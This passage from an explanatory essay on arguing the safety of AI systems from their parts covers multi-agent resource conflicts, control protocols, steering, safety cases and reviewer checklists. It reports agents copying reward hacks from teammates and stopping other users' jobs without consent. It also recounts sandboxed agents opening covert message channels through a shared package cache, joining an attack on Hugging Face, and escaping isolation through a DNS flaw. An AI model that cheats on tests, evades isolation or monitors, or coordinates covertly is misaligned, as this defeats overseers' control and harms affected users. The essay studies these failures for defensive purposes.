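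Agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together only if some rule has at least two conditions. If every rule has just one, then cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), and checking the agents separately gives the exact answer. Agents together can do more than the separate analyses assume, whereas leaking corners arise because the whole system can do less.

Spera concedes that the logic is old. Logicians have long known that rules with several conditions behave this way, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine minor permissions into a dangerous one. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), proves that the framework is equivalent to a simple fragment of Datalog, an established database query language. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ and has filed a provisional patent on the method.

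Spera analyzed 900 runs from two public collections of tasks that require several tools to find out how common joint dependencies are. At least one appeared in 42.6 percent of the runs, with 47.4 percent in one collection and 36.5 percent in the other. An automatic rule identified many of the dependencies, and human annotators checked only a tenth of the runs. A planned replication on two other collections had not been completed. The 42.6 percent figure suggests that rules with several conditions are common, but it includes harmless ones, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, so it doesn't measure how often they lead to anything dangerous.

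The theorem shows that checking each agent separately isn't enough, but an engineer can still pool the agents' capabilities and compute the closure of the joint set. This takes time roughly proportional to the size of the rule list, and it restores the guarantee if the list is complete. Adding a doubtful rule can only enlarge the closure, so it might make a safe team fail the check but can't make an unsafe team pass, whereas omitting a valid rule can.

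The hard part is therefore accounting for every relevant capability and combination. A hundred capabilities form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and someone has to decide which of these lead to something forbidden. An agent that can write and run code may also acquire capabilities that nobody listed.

### Resources that run out

A shared resource creates a similar problem. Each agent may be able to finish its work if it has the whole budget, even when the budget is too small for all of them at once. The two water tanks that shared one pump had this problem.

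Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested how AI agents handle such conflicts in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings. Researchers shared a budget of AI tokens, programmers shared a queue for merging code before a release, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and groups of friends shared a food order or a travel booking. In each scenario, they compared a single agent that served every user (a coordinator) with a team of agents that each served one user. They usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

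The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, with teams whose agents could message one another.

| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Merge queue | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with each patient's details spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

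With the shared orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

Scarcity alone does not explain these gaps, because the coordinator faced the same shortage. In one token scenario, four users wanted 288 million tokens from a budget of 100 million, and the best achievable value takes that shortage into account. Teams of eight or sixteen also scored lower than a lone agent serving one user without competitors.

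The causes differed between settings. In the token scenarios, most agents in large teams never acted, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent as teams grew from four to sixteen agents. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a good result for the group can hide harm to individual users.

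In the shared-booking cases, the agent that completed the purchase had nearly always been sent the user's request but often bought before reading it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the purchase until that agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73 percent of the failed Opus 5 runs no longer failed, compared with 46 percent when rerun without it.

Most of these failures would disappoint users rather than endanger them, though the clinic and nine of the booking scenarios involve health or safety. Some of the gaps depend on how the researchers set up the teams. In the booking tests, the software let an agent act while messages were still waiting. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent.

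### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also influence one another when they have ample resources and no dangerous combination of tools. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

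Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's previous submissions. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record showed only honest work.

Part of the increase came from the instructions, not the teammates. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents that read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents that did not read it. Another experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, and adding the first one raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent.

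Cheats spread even when they were rejected. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and that any visible cheat also shows them a working method. Warnings from honest agents helped most before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82 percent for an accepted one.

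Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 submissions copied the planted agent.

How much cheating spreads therefore depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. The results show that an agent's low rate of cheating on its own is a poor predictor of its rate in a team. They do not measure how often cheating spreads in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and all the tasks were programming problems in which cheating was the only way to pass.

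### Problems that nobody owns

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the single agent and the team each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 percent of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

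No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the safety goal required treating at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if the program discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents would sacrifice.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a developer cannot assume that a team that does well on one task will do well on another.

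Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to each other. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, whether any noticed harm to patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Across the models, the single agent's advantage over the team averaged 24 points, but only 4 after accounting for these three behaviours. This evidence is correlational, and the model that read the transcripts already knew how each run had turned out. The link was also weaker in the news task.

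Having teammates review one another's work or use a group chat did not reliably close the gap with the single agent, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for the system's safety, with authority to change any file. This brought teams back into the single agent's range on the sepsis task, but Opus 4.6 teams still fell 8 points short on the news task. The specification alone had little effect on how often teams tested the program. All the experiments used Claude models.

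### When isolation fails

A developer might try to prevent such effects by keeping agents apart. In July 2026, OpenAI tried to do this in a cybersecurity evaluation by launching tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the isolation failed.

The agents could all install software from the same package repository, which wasn't designed to keep different users' activity separate. Some agents noticed traces of others there and began leaving messages by creating directories in the repository's cache, which required no more permission than installing a package. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

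METR concludes that the agents together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone. One example in the web version from Redwood Research (2026), which took part in the investigation, closely fits Spera's theorem. An agent could trigger the scoring of its task only by submitting its work, which ended its run. Some agents therefore arranged for information about the scoring to reach others that were still running. No agent could both submit its work and use what that revealed, but the message board let agents combine these two capabilities.

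The agents did not act independently either. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90 percent joined quickly.

The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and their data did not include all the communication. They examined only a short period, and the problem had begun earlier. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

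Wrongly assuming that agents cheat independently can make a safety estimate wrong by a factor of thousands. Suppose a developer runs four agents and needs at least one to stay honest. If each cheats 7 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four cheat in about one run in 42,000. But if the other three can see the first agent's accepted cheat and each copies it 94 percent of the time, as in Vaid's teams, all four cheat in about 6 percent of runs. A developer who uses the lower estimate in a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe, needs evidence that the agents are independent.

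### What a contract could exclude

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the assume-guarantee rules used for physical components to learning agents. Its contracts can certify safety only if the agents' separate obligations together imply the shared objective.

For joint capabilities, such a contract is easy to write once the dangerous combinations are known. In the hospital example, it only needs to require that the agent with access to patient records never passes them to the agent that sends email. The operator can enforce this through access controls, without relying on either agent's good behaviour. The contract doesn't cover dangerous combinations that nobody identified, or channels that nobody knew about, such as OpenAI's package repository.

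The operator can set quotas on shared resources. If sixteen agents share 100 million tokens, a limit of 6.25 million each prevents them from exceeding the total. Permissions can likewise prevent an agent from stopping another user's jobs. The drawback of quotas is wasted capacity, because an urgent job that needs 10 million tokens cannot run even if other agents leave their quotas unused. Quotas also cannot make an idle agent start work or choose the most valuable job.

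It is much harder to rule out behaviour that changes when an agent works with others. A contract could require an agent never to write code just to fit a test, whatever its teammates do, but nobody can prove that a large language model will comply. A weaker contract could require this only on the assumption that the shared record contains no cheats. A single cheat would then break the assumption for every agent that sees it, and in Vaid's teams 4 percent of agents cheated even when the record contained only honest work.

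An operator can instead monitor what agents do. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents a program that checks an agent's tool calls against a contract and distinguishes violations of the agent's guarantee from violations of the assumption about its surroundings. Such a monitor could block an agent from editing a test file. It would have more trouble with code written to fit the test, because the agent would save a genuine solution with the same tool call. Even Vaid's purpose-built detector was right about only 78 percent of the submissions it flagged in the first experiment, before Vaid revised it.

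Blocking individual actions may also leave the agent free to cause harm in another way. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that the guarantees from run-time monitoring cover only single steps or short horizons. In one of those studies, a monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly.

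## Arguing from safe parts to a safe AI system

Quotas, access rules and monitors each deal with one part of an AI system or one kind of failure. To conclude that the whole system is safe, a developer needs an argument that joins the parts. Engineers could make such an argument for vehicles and circuits because they had a state, a model of how it changes, a defined unsafe set, limits on the inputs, and a full account of which parts affect which. The table compares a drone with a deployed language model or agent on these points.

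| Requirement | Drone | Language model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Ten to thirteen numbers | Everything the model has read and written; for an agent, also files, websites and other people's actions |
| Model of change | Equations of motion | Exact for the network, missing for the world's response to it |
| Unsafe set | An inequality, such as a separation below five miles | A written policy or a classifier's verdict |
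| Limits on inputs | Wind up to a stated speed | Any text that fits into the model |
| Couplings | Visible in the equations | Tools and messages the developer listed, plus any channel nobody noticed |

Developers know the network's own behaviour more precisely than any other part of the system, because they hold the weights and can compute exactly how likely the model is to produce each next token. They also know its state exactly, but the state is very large. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) treats the key–value cache, a transformer's stored record of every token so far, as the state. In Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, the cache gains 262,144 numbers with each token, so after a thousand tokens the state has about 262 million variables.

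The lack of a defined unsafe set is a bigger problem, because without one there is no safety property to prove. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its main categories from law, using "catastrophic" risks from a California statute and "systemic" risks from the EU AI Act. A panel can apply such categories to an incident afterward, but a verifier can't evaluate them at every state.

An agent's couplings can also change while it runs. Unlike a drone, whose pitch never starts to depend on a new variable, an agent that can write files can open a new channel, as OpenAI's agents did through the package repository.

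### Reachability over a language model's hidden states

Karnik and Bansal tried to supply a state, a model of change and an unsafe set small enough for reachability analysis. Bansal is also a co-author of DeepReach. Their method, BRT-Align, treats the writing of a response as a path through the network's internal values:

1. Take as the state z the values in the network's 20th layer for the latest token.
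2. Define the unsafe set with a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. If c is the probability it gives that the text so far is offensive, the target function is ℓ = 0.5 − c, which is zero or below for offensive text.
3. Train a second network to predict V(z), the lowest value that ℓ will take during the rest of the response.
4. While V stays above a chosen threshold, leave the model alone. Otherwise try small random changes to z and continue from the one with the highest predicted value.

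The trained network, used only as a monitor on Llama 2 7B, flagged 98.5 percent of the offensive responses and passed 75 percent of the others. On one test set, 14 percent of Llama 2 7B's responses were offensive. At that rate, a thousand responses would produce 139 correct alarms, 215 false alarms and two misses. The warnings came seven to ten tokens ahead on average.

Some of those false alarms may be correct warnings. Karnik and Bansal judged the monitor by whether the finished response was offensive, but V predicts the worst classifier score at any point in the response. A response that the classifier rates as offensive halfway through but acceptable at the end is in the backward reachable tube, but not in the backward reachable set for the final moment.

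The table gives the share of normally offensive responses that became inoffensive with steering, averaged over three test sets.

| Model | Better of two earlier methods | BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 33% | 85% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 73% |
| Ministral 8B | 38% | 69% |
| Falcon 7B | 30% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 67% |

These are large improvements, but between 15 and 46 percent of the responses stayed offensive. Steering also made responses less relevant to their prompts. For example, one steered reply included a question about how the reader would feel in the shoes of a snowstorm.

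One of the method's simplifications is conservative. Karnik and Bansal compute V as if nobody will intervene later. The best possible steering could only raise V, so the exact tube under this assumption would include some states that steering can still save.

Several other steps lose soundness. The 20th-layer values z do not form a self-contained subsystem, because the next values also depend on the cache. BRT-Align assumes that z alone determines what follows, whereas a sound analysis would treat the missing cache as a disturbance chosen by an opponent. BRT-Align also assumes that the model always picks its most likely token, but many deployed models choose at random among likely ones. Allowing an opponent to pick any token with a nonzero probability would restore soundness, but almost every state would then be classified as unsafe.

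Training can introduce another dangerous error. The version of BRT-Align behind these figures learns from the rule

V(z_t) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z_t) + γ · min{ ℓ(z_t), V(z_{t+1}) }

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes learning more stable. At γ = 1 the rule gives the exact minimum, and any smaller γ gives a value at or above it. Suppose ℓ is 0.4 at every token until the last, where it falls to −0.1. With γ = 0.99, the rule classifies the response as safe at positions 23 or more tokens before the end, and with γ = 0.9, at positions three or more tokens before the end. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) starts from the exact equation for a system that can choose its actions, but it too uses a discounted approximation in high dimensions.

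The search in step 4 adds to the problem because the value network was trained on unsteered responses. Its predictions for altered states are extrapolations, and picking the highest prediction favours states whose value the network overestimates. The tweet classifier then scores the result, so an offensive reply that the classifier misses counts as a success. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that offensive language is only one kind of harm and that misinformation and encouragement of self-harm need other classifiers.

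*BarrierSteer* (2026) keeps the randomness of token choice in its model of the dynamics. It corrects the hidden state locally at each token using a *control barrier function*, which limits how fast the state may approach the edge of the safe set. A learned classifier again defines the safe set, so even perfect enforcement would guarantee only that the classifier keeps labeling the state safe.

### Guaranteed safe AI

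*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes supplying the missing requirements explicitly. It requires a *world model*, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which states the property the system must satisfy; and a *verifier*, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification in that model. For the antibiotic device described earlier, the world model is the equation for the drug in the blood, the safety specification is the concentration limit, and the verifier is the pair of proof programs.

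The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects. The same condition keeps an analysis sound when an engineer drops a variable. The definition is less strict about the guarantee, which can be only asymptotic, like a grid solver's, in which case it need not hold for any actual computation.

If nobody can write the world model by hand, a program might learn it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent refine its model from experience and build a symbolic version of it for a verifier to analyse. The proposal relies on earlier work that measures the error of such abstractions. The result would be sound only if that measurement bounded the error in every state the system can reach. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that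 accurate prediction alone doesn't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or evaluation can also lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson argues that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data on the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same point about biology, where the function of roughly 40 percent of human RNA is unknown.

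Because of this ignorance, over-approximation gives loose bounds. If nobody knows what a molecule does in the body, a sound world model must include the possibility that it kills the patient, and the verifier will reject the molecule. A developer can make the model more useful by assuming that the molecule's effects are mild, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption being true.

Proponents can partly answer this from the definition, which requires the world model to be only as detailed as the specification demands. The world model for a dosing device, for example, doesn't have to describe the whole body. This works for narrow devices but much less well for a general assistant, whose relevant effects include whatever users do with its answers.

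In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, an advocate of provably safe AI, accepts most of Dickson's specific points but draws a different conclusion. Omohundro concedes that the limited use of formal methods today is some evidence of serious difficulties, but expects adversaries to become much more powerful and AI much better at mathematics over the next decade, making past experience a poor guide. Better mathematics makes proofs easier to find, but it doesn't provide the missing measurements of the physical world, which are the stronger half of Dickson's objection.

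The two sides also disagree about competition. The FAR.AI speaker who criticises formal verification welcomes verified software tools but considers them no substitute for safety work on general AI. He or she also doubts that developers who build only verified systems could compete. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, would remove that disadvantage with a law banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as existing law bans drugs that lack them. But the evidence for drugs comes from clinical trials on samples of patients, so a law modelled on drug approval would require statistical bounds, which are much easier to obtain than proofs.

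### What became of ARIA's programme

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its original aims, in the plan of early 2024, were to show that frontier AI can do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verifiable "gatekeepers".

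In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of its Safeguarded AI programme that was to train specialised AI models to use the programme's tools, and moved that part's £18 million to the tools themselves. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had advanced faster than expected, so training specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile.

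In *Safeguarded AI*, an updated plan from May 2026, the new director, Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and ends in late 2027. By May the tooling work was fully funded, but some of the money for applications was still unallocated.

In these tools, AI agents search for a proof or certificate and a small trusted program checks it, so nobody has to trust the agents. People must still trust the specification and its assumptions, and Ammann wants better ways for them to audit those. As evidence that verified software can withstand attack, the plan cites seL4, a verified operating system kernel that held up under sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

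Software suits this approach because its rules are written down. Omohundro likewise points to effective verification methods for software, operating systems and chips. Verified software could also provide the reliable list of couplings required in the table above. If a verified operating system controls which agents can read which files, the limits hold whatever the agents try. But the proof doesn't show whether a permitted message is harmful.

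### Safety cases

Developers who can't prove a system safe can still make a *safety case* for it, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a report that argues from evidence, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. The writer of a safety case breaks the main claim into narrower ones until test results, proofs or operating records can support each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument must be defensible, and describes the debate over safety cases for frontier AI as still young.

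In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation.

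OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with different safeguards at each stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists four layers: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a human response. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's training to prevent harm. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the July attack on Hugging Face showed that isolation is not enough either.

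The document's research stage shows how a safety case could work, though the document is not one itself. The main claim might be that a model in training cannot do serious harm through the internet. This would rest on three narrower claims: isolation usually keeps the model offline, monitors notice an escape, and staff stop it in time. An incident on 20 September tested all three. An agent exploited a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run stopped only after two and a half hours.

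OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This promise is a contract that assumes somebody gives the order. In September, detecting and deciding took most of the two and a half hours. A safety case that cites the 35 seconds therefore also needs evidence about how quickly people decide, and an argument about how much harm a model could do in the meantime.

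### Combining failure probabilities

Safety cases often have to combine failure rates. Suppose a system has 20 parts, each of which breaks its promise in at most 1 percent of runs, and the system is safe whenever all the promises hold. Then

P(system fails) ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 + … + 0.01 = 20 × 0.01 = 20%

This *union bound* is valid no matter how the failures depend on one another. Assuming independence would lower it only slightly, from 20 percent to 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2 percent. But the bound assumes that the list of promises is complete, because the sum omits any dangerous combination that breaks none of them.

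If a system has many parts, each part needs a very low failure rate. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's document mentions a research project that put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes math problem. If each agent had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious incident, the upper bound on that chance for the whole project would be 1 percent.

Splitting a system can also require more statistical testing. To keep the 20-part system's failure rate at or below 1 percent, each part may fail in at most 0.05 percent of runs. For 99.9 percent confidence that all 20 bounds hold together, each part needs about 19,800 tests without a failure, or 396,000 in total. Testing the whole system supports the same claim with only 688 failure-free runs, provided they represent real use. Decomposition therefore helps most when a developer can prove properties of the parts or reuse one part's evidence in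 many systems.

Redundant safeguards require a different calculation, because harm occurs only if all of them miss. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes stacking interventions "to create safety through redundancy". If two safeguards each miss 1 percent of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, 0.01 percent of dangerous actions get past both (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). Without independence, as many as 1 percent could get past both, because the safeguards might miss exactly the same actions.

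Even weak dependence matters. If each safeguard misses with probability p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two safeguards each miss 1 percent of cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.1, both miss the same case 0.11 percent of the time, 11 times the rate for independent safeguards. If one flaw defeats every safeguard in 0.5 percent of cases, adding more safeguards with the same flaw cannot bring the joint miss rate below 0.5 percent.

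OpenAI's package repository was such a weakness in July, because the agents used it both to exchange messages and to reach the internet. Multiplying the failure rates for "agents stay apart" and "agents stay offline" would have given a badly wrong result. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks in two layers that it describes as independent. To show with 99.9 percent confidence that the joint miss rate is at most 0.01 percent, without assuming independence, a developer would need to test both layers together about 69,000 times with no joint miss. Even that result wouldn't cover an adversary who searches for the cases both layers miss.

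### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer of a piecewise safety argument can ask:

1. What is the claim, for which deployment and over what period? A rate "per run" means little without the number of runs.
2. Who or what decides that a failure has occurred? If it is a classifier, how often does it miss one, and did the developer use the same classifier for training and evaluation?
3. What does the chosen state leave out? Did the developer let the missing variables take their worst values, or ignore them?
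4. What limits do the proofs or tests place on inputs, and what does the system do when an input exceeds them?
5. Through which channels can the parts affect one another? Include shared files, services, budgets and models, and ask who searched for channels that nobody had listed.
6. Can all the parts keep their promises at once, with the same controls and resources?
7. Does another part's guarantee, or evidence about the outside world, support every assumption? Do both sides give the quantities the same meaning?
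8. In which direction can each approximation err, and does any later step reverse that direction?
9. Does each number come from a proof, a sample or a judgement? For a sample, what distribution did the tests come from, and with what confidence does the bound hold?
10. Where did the developer multiply failure rates, and what evidence shows that the failures are independent?
11. Would the argument have approved the system before a known incident, such as the one in July 2026? If so, which step has changed since?
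12. Which changes to the model, its tools or the number of agents would require the developer to repeat the analysis?
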